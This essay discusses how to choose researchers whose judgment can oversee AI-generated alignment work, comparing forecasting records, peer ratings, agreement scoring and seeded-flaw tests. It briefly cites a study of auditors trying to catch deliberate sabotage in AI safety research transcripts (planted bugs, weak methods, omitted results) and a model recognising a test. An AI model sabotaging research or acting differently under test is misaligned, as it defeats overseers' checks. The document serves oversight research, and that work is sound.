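These correlations are large for psychology, but someone who selected people by their past scores would still often choose wrong. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 means that whichever of two people did better in the first half of a season will also do better in the second half about 63% of the time. At 0.66, the figure is 73%. The volunteers' records were probably less consistent partly because they were so short.

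The 57% and 53% refer to lasting differences between forecasters, not to how much of what happened in the world anyone could foresee. "Past performance" includes both how much people forecast and how accurate they were. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made was the better predictor until about 40 questions had resolved, perhaps because people who kept revising their answers were more diligent. Among the paid workers, who all had to make at least five forecasts a week, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

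In both seasons, it took only 20 questions for past performance to predict later accuracy better than the psychological traits did. With longer records, adding the traits improved the predictions little or not at all, so a selector who has good records can skip the intelligence test.

All these questions were about geopolitics, and most participants probably had no deep knowledge of the topics. Himmelstein and colleagues suspect that a record would be even more informative where forecasters know the field, but they did not test this. Other evidence suggests the subject matters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the correlates of success. Leech and colleagues put the correlation between people's calibration inside and outside their speciality at only about 0.39. The review *Comparing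 top forecasters and domain experts* suggests that expertise could matter a good deal in machine learning, and that it might be better to look for competent professionals who are keen on forecasting than for generalists. Someone choosing a panel should therefore ask alignment researchers for predictions about alignment experiments rather than geopolitics.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose one researcher's true mean Brier score is 0.04 better than another's. That is about the difference between a calibrated person who always says 80% or 20% and one who always says 86% or 14%. On any single question the better researcher may do worse, so suppose the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.20 from question to question. After n independent questions, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.20/√n. The true gap equals two standard errors when

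0.04 = 2 × 0.20/√n, so √n = 10 and n = 100.

| Resolved questions | Standard error | True gap, in standard errors | Chance that the better researcher is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.6 | 74% |
| 25 | 0.040 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 1.4 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 200 | 0.014 | 2.8 | 99.8% |

The number of questions needed depends on the selector's purpose. A selector choosing between two people will do much better with 25 questions than with a coin toss, but showing a sceptic that the difference is real takes far more. After 100 questions, the true gap is about two standard errors, but the measured gap varies around it and will fall short of that threshold about half the time. Raising the chance of exceeding the threshold to 80% takes about 200 questions. The number also grows with the square of the precision required, so a true gap of 0.02 would take 400 questions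 to reach two standard errors.

This fits the finding that a record predicts better than psychological tests after 20 questions. The tests are weak predictors, so a short record can improve on them and still rank many people wrongly.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which questions about AI often are not. Ten forecasts about how one new model will behave may all go wrong together if the model turns out to be more capable than anyone expected. For groups of m related questions, where the score differences within a group have correlation r, n questions are worth only

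n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. A hundred questions in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth 100/3.7, or about 27. The better researcher would then be ahead about 85% of the time instead of 98%. So a selector learns more from a few questions about each of many unrelated experiments than from many questions about one.

Choosing people by their scored predictions can take months. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters by their rank at the end of seasons that lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions each. That is too slow for a selector who has to appoint a panel next month.

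### What an hour of testing can predict

The most ambitious quick method is the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which takes an hour and combines cognitive tasks with questions about real future events. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. This would be a correlation of about 0.87, much higher than any in the tournament data above.

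Variance here means how much people differ in forecasting accuracy. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes the project's main study, in which 1,194 people made forecasts in several waves. As they had specified in advance, the researchers used answers from waves 2, 4 and 6 to predict accuracy in waves 1 and 7, which were about a month apart. For each quantity, such as the annual change in US food prices in May 2024, participants gave five increasing numbers that described how likely they thought different values were, instead of a single probability.

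*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main study used 36 questions, all about the future value of a time series. The pilot's topics ranged over economics, politics and popular entertainment, and laypeople could understand all of them. So the best-supported reading of the 75% is that the test predicts how well members of the public will extrapolate other familiar quantities over the following weeks. This is an achievement, but it is quite different from predicting who can tell whether a safety result will hold up.

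Some of the predictive power also comes from using people's accuracy on some forecasts to predict their accuracy on others. In the main study, scores on the cognitive tasks alone had a correlation of about 0.67 with forecasting accuracy, or 45% of the variance. These tasks include recognising that 9 in 100 is a smaller chance than 1 in 10, revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and continuing a series of numbers. A computer can mark them immediately. The forecasting questions take only minutes to answer, but nobody can mark them until the outcomes are known.

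Even 45% is far more than the 11% to 14% that similar traits explained in the geopolitical tournament. One likely reason is that continuing a number series is more like forecasting a price than forecasting an election. If so, the cognitive tasks may again be less predictive on questions about alignment.

Most of them also give more information about people of low ability than about people of high ability, according to Merkle and colleagues. This makes them better at picking out candidates who can barely reason about probability than at ranking candidates who all do it well, and few alignment researchers are likely to be in the first group. A predictor can fail when candidates are too similar. Education was the strongest background predictor among the tournament's volunteers, but it predicted nothing among the paid workers, only 11% of whom had a bachelor's degree. A panel's candidates would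 be too similar because most of them would have advanced degrees.

The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters did, so the test can identify good forecasters whom tournaments have not. But only two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a selector who kept only the top quarter of test-takers would reject a third of them.

### Scoring people against the crowd

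Intersubjective scoring rates people on how close their forecasts are to those of other forecasters, so it can be done before outcomes are known. It relies on the average of many forecasts usually being more accurate than most of the individual forecasts.

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, use what they call an expected Brier score. They work out the score a person would get under each possible outcome, then average those scores using the crowd's probabilities. In their example, a student thinks there is a 15% chance of finishing a dissertation by the end of the year, and a crowd of experts says 25%. The student's Brier score will be 0.7225 if the dissertation is finished and 0.0225 if not, so the expected score is

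0.25 × 0.7225 + 0.75 × 0.0225 = 0.1975.

For a forecast p and a crowd forecast c, this score equals (p − c)² + c(1 − c). The second term is the same for everyone, so the scores of people who answer the same questions differ only because of how far their forecasts are from the crowd's.

The three researchers tested the method on 12 questions about the economy, politics and COVID-19, focusing on 175 people who took part in all five rounds. People's average expected scores correlated at 0.66 with their real Brier scores. To check that this didn't depend on particular questions, the researchers split 11 of them into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Expected scores on one group predicted real accuracy on the other almost as well as real scores did. A single person chosen this way was roughly as accurate as the average of a much larger random sample.

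The method worked mainly by removing people who make large errors, and it distinguished among poor forecasters better than among good ones. This makes sense because someone far from a sensible crowd is usually wrong. But the rare person who is right when the crowd is wrong gets an equally bad expected score. Suppose the crowd gives an 80% chance that a safety method will still work on a larger model, and one researcher says 20%. The researcher's expected score is 0.52, against 0.16 for a colleague who repeats the crowd's view (lower is better). If the safety method then fails, the researcher's actual score is 0.04 and the colleague's is 0.64.

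This will happen too rarely to matter much on most subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but had a systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. If alignment researchers share a bias, scoring them against their own crowd will favour those who have it. Intersubjective scores therefore seem suitable for excluding careless forecasters early, but not for deciding which remaining candidate has the best judgment.

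### Easy questions and borrowed answers

The most common complaint about forecasting records is that people can improve them by choosing easy questions. Someone who says 95% to twenty near-certainties will probably get a Brier score close to zero, the best possible, while someone who honestly answers 60% on hard questions can expect 0.24 and may know much more. Forecasters can also improve their scores by waiting, because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches.

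The tournament data can be used to test how much this matters, since participants could choose what to forecast and when. Himmelstein and colleagues compared three measures of a person's past accuracy. The simplest compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. The second also adjusted for how early the forecast was made. The third, based on the item response models used for school tests, also estimated how well each question separated good forecasters from bad ones. With all the available questions, models using the simplest measure explained 34% of the differences in later accuracy in the first season and 41% in the second, while models using the third measure explained 57% and 53%.

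A selector can get much of this benefit without the statistics by giving every candidate the same questions and deadline. The complaint is harder to answer for records that already exist. The Prediction Archive, a public database, uses AI to find and score tens of thousands of past predictions by well-known people. It ranks these people by the Wilson score, a statistical estimate that gives credit for a longer record (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Prediction Archive*). Under the usual version, someone who was right 80 times out of 100 ranks above someone who was right 9 times out of 10, because the cautious estimates of their true accuracy are 71% and 60%. Tabarrok was surprised to find himself in first place, ahead of the economist Bryan Caplan, who had been more accurate but made fewer predictions. He warns that some of the statements the AI counts as predictions seem to be about events already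 under way. The Wilson score also doesn't account for difficulty, so a high rank may reflect a preference for safe predictions rather than good judgment.

A newer problem is that a candidate's record may reflect an AI's skill instead of their own. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still outscored every bot. But a candidate with no particular skill could now submit a bot's answers for a year and build a respectable record.

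Selectors can guard against this by supervising candidates while they forecast, or by giving all of them the same AI tools and measuring what each person adds. The second option is closer to the real job, since a panel that reviews AI-generated research will have AI help. But it may take more questions to tell candidates apart, because those who start from the same AI forecast will tend to differ less.

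### When everyone follows the best record

A more surprising objection is that accurate public records can make a community worse at recognising its experts. Huang's *Track Records* shows this with a computer model in which scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. The possible rates are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates their beliefs with some error, and predicts the next toss. Everyone can see everyone else's average Brier score.

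In the baseline version, the scientists use these scores only to decide whom they regard as reliable, and recognition soon goes to the people with the most accurate beliefs. In the other version, they also learn from one another by mixing their own conclusions with the average view of the colleagues with the best records. Scientists differ in how much of the community they consult, from 5% to 50%, and in how much weight they give those views. Over 600 simulated runs of 100 rounds, average accuracy was lower than when everyone worked alone, and the link between recognition and accuracy was much weaker.

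After a few tosses, some people with poor beliefs are near the top of the ranking by luck, and others copy them. Later tosses then do little to correct the ranking, because everyone believes nearly the same thing. Huang gives the example of two scientists who put the chance of heads at 70% and 72% when the truth is 70%. The first scientist's expected Brier score is better by only 0.0004. By the same calculation as for the two researchers above, it would take about 8,400 tosses for that gap to reach two standard errors.

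Huang tried two remedies. In the first, the scientists ignored the scores until the 51st round. Accuracy improved greatly once they began to consult one another. Recognition at first tracked accuracy as well as in the baseline, then less well as opinions converged. In the second, half the scientists chose their advisers at random. Accuracy improved and recognition tracked it more closely, but the gain in accuracy was much smaller than with the first remedy because random advisers are often bad. Bruner and Holman's model gives a more hopeful result: reliable people gather evidence and the others learn to listen to them. Huang attributes the difference partly to how gradually the scientists in that model learn whom to trust.

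The model describes scientists who rank and copy one another, so it does not show that an outside selector would be wrong to use track records. A selector can avoid the problem by collecting forecasts privately and keeping the scores secret until enough questions have resolved. But researchers will still read one another's papers, and every candidate may have seen a leading figure's opinion before answering the first question.

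Patience is the harder condition to meet. As Huang points out, experiments are often expensive, and researchers in many fields can't build a longer record just by waiting a few more days, as weather forecasters can. After 30 independent questions, the better of the two researchers in the earlier example would be ahead about 86% of the time. That may be good enough for a selector to appoint a panel member they can replace later, but not to publish a ranking that the rest of the field will follow.

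## Choosing people whom other researchers rate highly

A selector who can't wait months for forecasts to resolve can ask alignment researchers to name people whose judgment they trust. Colleagues see evidence of a researcher's evaluative judgment that outsiders rarely see. Her papers describe the projects that worked out, but the people she works with know which projects she told them to drop, which mistakes she caught in their drafts, and whether she changed her mind when the data contradicted her.

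The other reason to ask colleagues is the lack of an alternative. Their appraisals are one of Goldman's five sources of evidence, and they are available now, even for conceptual work, where there is almost no record of who has been right.

### Agreement in place of results

Alignment researchers have debated online what "good" research in their field means. In most applied fields, it can mean research that works, as when a drug cures a patient or a plane flies. Such direct evaluation isn't yet possible for research on aligning superintelligence, so calling that research good can only mean that people expect it to help, and a good researcher is someone whose work many people expect to help. This is true even of experiments on today's models, because researchers can only predict whether the results will be relevant to superintelligence.

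Some opinions also count more than others. When a leading figure praises a paper, others tend to believe the praise, and that person became a leading figure because others had earlier praised their work. People usually compare this to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, in which a link from a highly ranked page counts more than a link from an obscure one. It is called "eigen-evaluation", after the eigenvectors used in such calculations, or more plainly "peer-weighted reputation".

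People who defend relying on researchers' opinions of each other think it may be the best method available until someone can observe the results that matter, though they accept that it leaves far more room for error. It works best when everyone contributes their own judgment and gets worse as people defer more. A fast-growing field encourages deference because nobody has time to read everything and a familiar name is a convenient filter. Early arrivals had fewer competitors for attention, so a newcomer with equally good ideas has a harder time, especially if the ideas are conceptual. Someone with an unpopular argument about superintelligence can't prove it in the way an unknown inventor could win over sceptics about heavier-than-air flight by flying. Researchers also have a reason to choose work that high-status people already like. One suggested remedy is to have assessors compare proposals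 point by point with the names removed.

Critics reply that people can agree without deferring to anyone. If a roomful of people work out 67 × 23 in their heads, most will get 1,541. Anyone who disagrees can ask for the working and will either be convinced or find the mistake, so nobody's reputation matters. The critics think alignment should work the same way, with people giving reasons, questioning them repeatedly and making hidden assumptions explicit. On this view, a field where reputation settles most questions has failed, even if the difficulty of the subject explains why.

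The multiplication example works because everyone in the room can finish the check alone. Some conceptual arguments allow this in part. Anyone careful can notice a contradiction, or a step that assumes what it is meant to prove. But two careful people may still disagree about how likely a premise is, even after more questioning. So both sides seem to describe something real, and a selector can try to find out which description fits a particular candidate's reputation. If a researcher nominates someone for the oversight panel, the selector can ask the researcher for the nominee's main argument and the best objection to it. A nominator who can give neither is probably repeating somebody else's opinion.

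### How four people's votes become two people's influence

Suppose four researchers, A, B, C and D, each start with 25 points of influence. In every round, each person divides all their points among the colleagues whose judgment they trust, and the points they receive become their influence in the next round. A trusts only B, and B trusts only A. C gives half to A and half to D, while D gives half to A and half to C. The new totals are

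A′ = B + C/2 + D/2, B′ = A, C′ = D/2, D′ = C/2.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 50 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 56.3 | 37.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 56.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 57.8 | 40.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Long-run average | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

C and D lose half their remaining points in every round, and after ten rounds they have less than 0.05 points between them. A and B keep swapping the lead because each gives all their points to the other, but they average 50 points each. Giving A and B 50 points each is also the only division of the 100 points that another round of voting would leave unchanged, which makes it an eigenvector.

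The calculation uses only who trusts whom, so the final weights are the same whether A and B are the two best judges in the field or friends who share a mistake. C and D, who are outside the pair, both trust A, and this should count as some evidence of A's good judgment if they reached that opinion independently. B's half of the influence depends entirely on A's trust in B.

C and D ended up with nothing because they gave credit to an outsider and got none back. If they had trusted only each other, as A and B do, each pair would have kept 50 points. The procedure therefore rewards groups that ignore everyone else, which is a flaw in a method for finding good judges. If B gave a tenth of each vote to C, C and D would still end up with only about 9 points between them. PageRank deals with closed groups by giving every page a small fixed share. With its usual setting of 15%, A would have 45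 points, B 42, and C and D 6.5 each.

A selector who collects ratings should look at who gave each one before combining them. The selector can see from the raw votes that A has three supporters and B has one, but can't see this from the final weights.

### How AI safety programmes choose their judges

MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has published a detailed account of how it chose its mentors for winter 2024–25. Eighty-seven people applied, asking for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have 80. Staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and used the 12 who were available. The advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10 and reported how confident they were and any conflicts of interest. The median applicant had ratings from four advisors. MATS generally accepted people who averaged 7 or more, then took some who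 averaged between 5 and 7 to broaden the research, partly because it suspected its advisors still had biases.

MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisors, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their projects. MATS says it does this because its staff are not experts in every branch of the field, which would also be true of most people selecting an oversight panel. The later choices then depend on how well staff choose the advisors. MATS wanted advisors with experience in the AI existential safety community and a range of perspectives, and both are much easier to check than good judgment. Reputation affected one decision more directly, when MATS accepted a late applicant because that person was "very prominent" in the field.

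The advisors' ratings led MATS to accept 11 of the 18 applicants in oversight and control, but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Half the advisors worked on control or red-teaming and half on some kind of interpretability, so favouritism towards their own fields doesn't obviously explain the difference. Perhaps the interpretability applicants were weaker, or perhaps the advisors shared a low opinion of the area. We can't tell which from the ratings alone. Ratings matter more as competition grows, and *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but 27% for winter 2026.

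MATS at first kept its advisors anonymous so that they would rate people honestly. A commenter objected that outsiders could hardly audit the chain using statistics about the advisors' fields and employers, and suggested letting advisors choose to be named. MATS later named ten of the twelve. This seems a reasonable compromise, because outsiders can look for closed groups among the advisors without knowing who gave which rating.

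Funders face a similar choice. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, funders agree on four to twelve "recommenders" to read the applications, but keep the final say. Each recommender specifies how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant, and revises these figures after discussion. The funder does the same for the recommenders, deciding how far to defer to each based on the funder's own trust in them. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* also describes a simulated recommender that averages everyone's figures equally, regardless of reputation.

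The Survival and Flourishing Fund's choice of recommenders greatly affected where money went in 2025, when twelve of them, in three groups, recommended $34.33 million. The six in the main group recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, while three others, in a group focused on freedom, recommended $1,002,000. For SecureDNA, which works on biosecurity, the main group recommended $1,423,000 and the freedom group $77,000. The groups had different purposes, and conflicts of interest or expectations about what the others would fund may explain part of the gaps, so these figures don't show that anyone judged badly. For its 2026 round, the fund publicly asked for suggestions of people, or networks of people, to consider as recommenders.

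Manifund, a charitable funding platform, gives its chosen experts more freedom. In 2025 it announced ten "regrantors", each with a budget of at least $100,000 to spend on AI safety projects as they saw fit. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists three desired qualities: taste, access to promising projects, and hustle. Its first group of candidates for 2026 is past regrantors whose grants "looked good", so Manifund is at least trying to use a track record.

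The record is hard to interpret, though. Manifund's main success story is Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation that received $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus grew, merged with another organisation and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest in AI safety up to then. But a later grant is another expert opinion, and early opinions can influence later ones. Evan Hubinger backed Timaeus first, and two of the other regrantors added money because of his endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. Manifund also thinks that regrantors' public comments probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All these people may have been right about Timaeus, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate decisions would be. A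 success picked out afterwards is also little evidence about the regrantors' other grants.

Some people appear in several of these programmes. Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn advised MATS on its mentors and were Manifund regrantors in 2025. Ryan Kidd, who managed MATS's report on choosing mentors, was one of the regrantors who followed Hubinger. This overlap could arise because a few people have unusually good judgment, or because organisers in a small field keep asking people they already know.

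### What the programmes' ratings measure

MATS (2026) compared several kinds of ratings across five cohorts of fellows. The fellows are much less senior than candidates for an oversight panel, but there is little other data on how alignment researchers rate one another.

In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. A single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. The same fellows may also tend to have all four qualities. Either way, a selector who asks colleagues to rate a candidate's "evaluative judgment" may instead learn how impressive they find the candidate. It would probably be better to ask for particular cases,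 such as a time when the candidate doubted a result that everyone else believed, and what happened next.

Different raters also disagreed about the same people. Mentors rated the fellows, and separate reviewers scored the fellows' research plans. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between the two sets of scores of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. The reviewers' scores were almost unrelated to whether fellows later published. The choice of raters is therefore important, although the low correlations don't mean that either group was wrong, because plans and day-to-day work are different things and the scoring rules changed between cohorts.

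References are the most familiar form of peer nomination. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, mentors gave the 32 fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation an average of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the 54 without one. The difference is small, and knowing whether a fellow had such a reference did not improve predictions based on the central reviewers' scores.

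MATS has also tried to test research taste directly, by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the test. A randomly chosen applicant whom at least one mentor ranked had a 63% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked, where 50% would mean the test was useless. Test scores were almost unrelated to main application scores (a correlation of 0.03), so the test may measure something the application misses. But the mentors seem to have known the results, and their choices are themselves opinions about who is promising, which may not predict how good someone's work will be. For example, a MATS coding test predicted which applicants got in but had no relationship with how mentors later rated their work.

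### Whether highly rated experts are more accurate

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether peers can recognise accurate people by comparing peers' ratings with facts. They studied 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The participants worked in medicine, epidemiology, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, and ranged from near-novices to people with decades of experience.

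Each participant briefly described their training and experience. Everyone then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions relevant to the workshop. Each workshop had five to ten questions with factual answers, which the organisers took from sources such as unpublished experimental results and regulators' databases. Participants gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they were that the range contained the answer. They then saw one another's answers, usually discussed them with a facilitator, and privately answered again. The researchers scored how far each person's best guesses were from the truth, using a logarithmic scale so that one wild guess would not dominate the score.

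People agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with the average ratings from their peers at between 0.68 and 0.94. These correlations were high even at workshops where most participants were strangers and had only a one-minute introduction to judge by. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

Agreement about people's status was a poor predictor of their accuracy. In the table below, a negative correlation means that highly rated people made smaller errors.

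| Workshop | People | Questions | Peer rating and error, before discussion | Peer rating and error, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

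None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant. Every group had at least one accurate member, but Burgman and colleagues conclude that peer status can't identify these people and that the only way to find them is to test everyone.

The first part of that conclusion is stronger than the data support. In nine of the twelve correlations, more highly rated people tended to be more accurate. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 20 people has only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant result. The average across the six workshops, weighted by size, is about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after, and both just miss the usual threshold for significance. Five to ten questions are also too few to measure a person's accuracy well, which makes any real relationship look weaker. In the geopolitical tournament data, two halves of a record with about seven questions each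 had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.40. If the workshop scores were about as reliable, a measured correlation of 0.19 would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.19/√0.38, or 0.3, with people's lasting accuracy. So the results fit a weak but real tendency for respected experts to be more accurate, and fit a strong one much less well.

How useful this is for alignment depends on what peers know. The best argument for asking colleagues is that they have watched a person make judgments over several years, and people who have only heard a one-minute introduction lack that knowledge. At some workshops most people knew one another professionally. Burgman and colleagues say this made no difference to their overall findings, but six small groups are weak evidence for that. Participants also estimated quantities, whereas a panel would have to decide whether evidence supports a conclusion.

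In the workshops, everyone's average error fell after discussion. The average of the group's final answers was about as good as the most highly rated person's, or better, except in risk analysis, where that person came second in the group and slightly beat the average. Among the frog ecologists, the correlation changed from 0.19 to −0.47, mainly because several of the most experienced people improved a lot after clarifying the questions and hearing other views. They may have had knowledge that was hard to use without discussion, and a selector who scored only their first answers would have missed it.

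### Scoring people by agreement about cases

Peers can also help identify good judges without rating anyone. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) give people the same yes-or-no cases and measure how often each person's answers match everyone else's. Like intersubjective forecast scoring, the method needs no answer key. Because people judge cases instead of colleagues, fame doesn't raise anyone's score directly.

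The reasoning is simple. Suppose person i is right with probability pᵢ, and a colleague is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected rate of agreement is

pᵢp + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p).

For two people j and i, the difference between their expected rates of agreement with that colleague is

(pⱼ − pᵢ)(2p − 1).

If a colleague is right 70% of the time, they will agree with someone who is right 80% of the time on 62% of cases, and with someone who is right 60% of the time on 54%. This difference disappears if the colleague is right only half the time, and reverses below that. A colleague who is right 40% of the time will agree with the better judge on 44% of cases and with the worse one on 48%. With many colleagues, the same holds for their average accuracy, so the method needs a group that is right more than half the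 time on average.

Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four sets of cases whose answers were known.

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation of agreement with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in mammograms | 101 | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer in images of lesions | 40 | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasts | 90 | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations are much higher than those Burgman and colleagues found between peer ratings and accuracy. About 20 to 30 cases were enough to identify the better judges reliably. Accurate people tended to agree with one another, while inaccurate people made many different mistakes. A selector could try this by giving every candidate the same 30 research claims and asking each person privately whether the claims would hold up.

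The method fails on what Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked" cases, where most people are wrong. Someone's agreement with others predicted their accuracy on cases the majority got right, but not on these. A person can therefore have an excellent overall score and still be no help on wicked cases. Picking whoever is most confident has the same weakness. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people after they had answered a perceptual task and took the more confident answer each time. These answers were usually more accurate than those of the better member of the pair, but less accurate when most participants were wrong, because people's confidence followed the answer others would give instead of the correct one.

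Shared errors can make this method fail even if the group is right on average. In simulations where people partly followed an opinion leader, Kurvers and colleagues found that the link between agreement and accuracy weakened but nearly always remained. They warn that the link can break down if some subgroups are more alike than others. Suppose six of ten reviewers learned the same theory of how models behave, always give the same answer as one another and are right 60% of the time. The other four think independently and are right 80% of the time. The average accuracy is 68%, but each of the six agrees with the other nine reviewers 80% of the time on average, compared with 60% for each of the four, so a selector who relied on agreement would choose the worse reviewers.

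Kurvers and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people are right more often than not on most yes-or-no questions. They could check this assumption because doctors eventually found out which patients had cancer. Nobody can check it for arguments about systems much more capable than humans. Bowkis and colleagues expect people's judgment to be systematically flawed on some of the tasks that matter most for safety.

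A method from Drazen Prelec and colleagues can sometimes find the right answer when only a minority gives it. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose seven of ten reviewers think a safety result will hold for a larger model, and expect only 5% of the panel to disagree. The other three have noticed that the model could recognise the test. They know that most people have missed this, so they expect 30% to say no. The average prediction for "no" is 12.5% and the actual share is 30%, so the method picks "no". It would make the same choice if the three held a mistaken theory that the other seven had never heard of, and it can't help if nobody has noticed the problem.

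## Testing people on work whose flaws are known

In a seeded-flaw test, testers insert errors into some pieces of research, leave others unchanged, and give candidates the whole set without saying which is which. They then count how many errors each candidate catches. Because the testers planted the errors, they know about them even if every candidate misses them.

The testers know the answers in advance, so results come in days, whereas forecasts can take months to resolve. If the marker doesn't see names, a candidate's fame can't affect the score. The task is also close to what an oversight panel would do. The selector needs expert help to set the test, but planting an error is much easier than finding one. For example, anyone competent in machine learning can put some of a model's test questions into its training data and leave the paper's conclusion unchanged. Making sure that the unaltered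 papers are sound is harder.

Credentials and experience may be poor guides to who reviews well. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal whose editors score every review from 1 to 5. Academic rank, training in statistics or critical appraisal, and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. Working at a university hospital did, but only weakly, and a model that used everything in the survey was barely better than chance at telling acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones. The journal stops using people who regularly review badly, so the remaining reviewers may have been too similar for these predictors to work well. Candidates for a panel would be too similar in the same way.

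### A proposal to test alignment researchers

A 2025 proposal would apply this kind of test to AI safety. Organisers would give AI safety researchers faulty research outputs, or a faulty model, and see whether they caught the flaws. The proposal's author worries that handing research over to AI systems of roughly human ability will seem to go well at first, and that people will become complacent. The test is therefore meant more to find out how well researchers in general can judge such work than to rank them.

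If the researchers missed fairly simple flaws, the author would infer that they can't be expected to find complex ones easily. That would be a problem even if no AI were scheming, and even setting aside whether a technique would still work on a superintelligence. Finding the simple flaws would be less informative, because people who find those may still miss complex ones. A failure might also have a mundane cause, such as volunteers reading less carefully than a panel would before a major release.

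Nobody appears to have run the experiment as proposed. The author has mostly stopped working on it and now thinks the original design mostly wouldn't work, though a similar one might.

The closest thing to this kind of test is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), in which 25 people with varying experience of machine learning and AI safety read records of research projects and judged whether someone had sabotaged them. Sabotage meant any deliberate action that would lead the experiment to a wrong main result, such as adding a bug to the code, trying only poor training methods, leaving out some results, or answering a different question from the one posed. The auditors could use AI assistance and had five guesses at how the sabotage worked. They struggled even though they knew they were looking for sabotage.

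Asking how the sabotage worked is useful because otherwise a reviewer who rejects a flawed paper for a bad reason gets full credit. Five guesses may be too many, since a list of five common mistakes will sometimes include the right one by luck.

### Why the reviewer who catches more flaws may be worse

Suppose two reviewers each read ten flawed papers and ten sound ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
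|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged (hits) | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sound papers flagged (false alarms) | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Flagged papers that are flawed | 57% | 86% |
| Approved papers that are flawed | 33% | 31% |

A scores higher if the testers count only the flawed papers each person flags. But A flags most papers, flawed or sound, and by that count someone who flagged every paper without reading it would score higher than both of them.

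Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise an alarm. They imagine that every paper gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Flawed papers arouse more suspicion on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reviewer flags everything above some threshold. The distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime):

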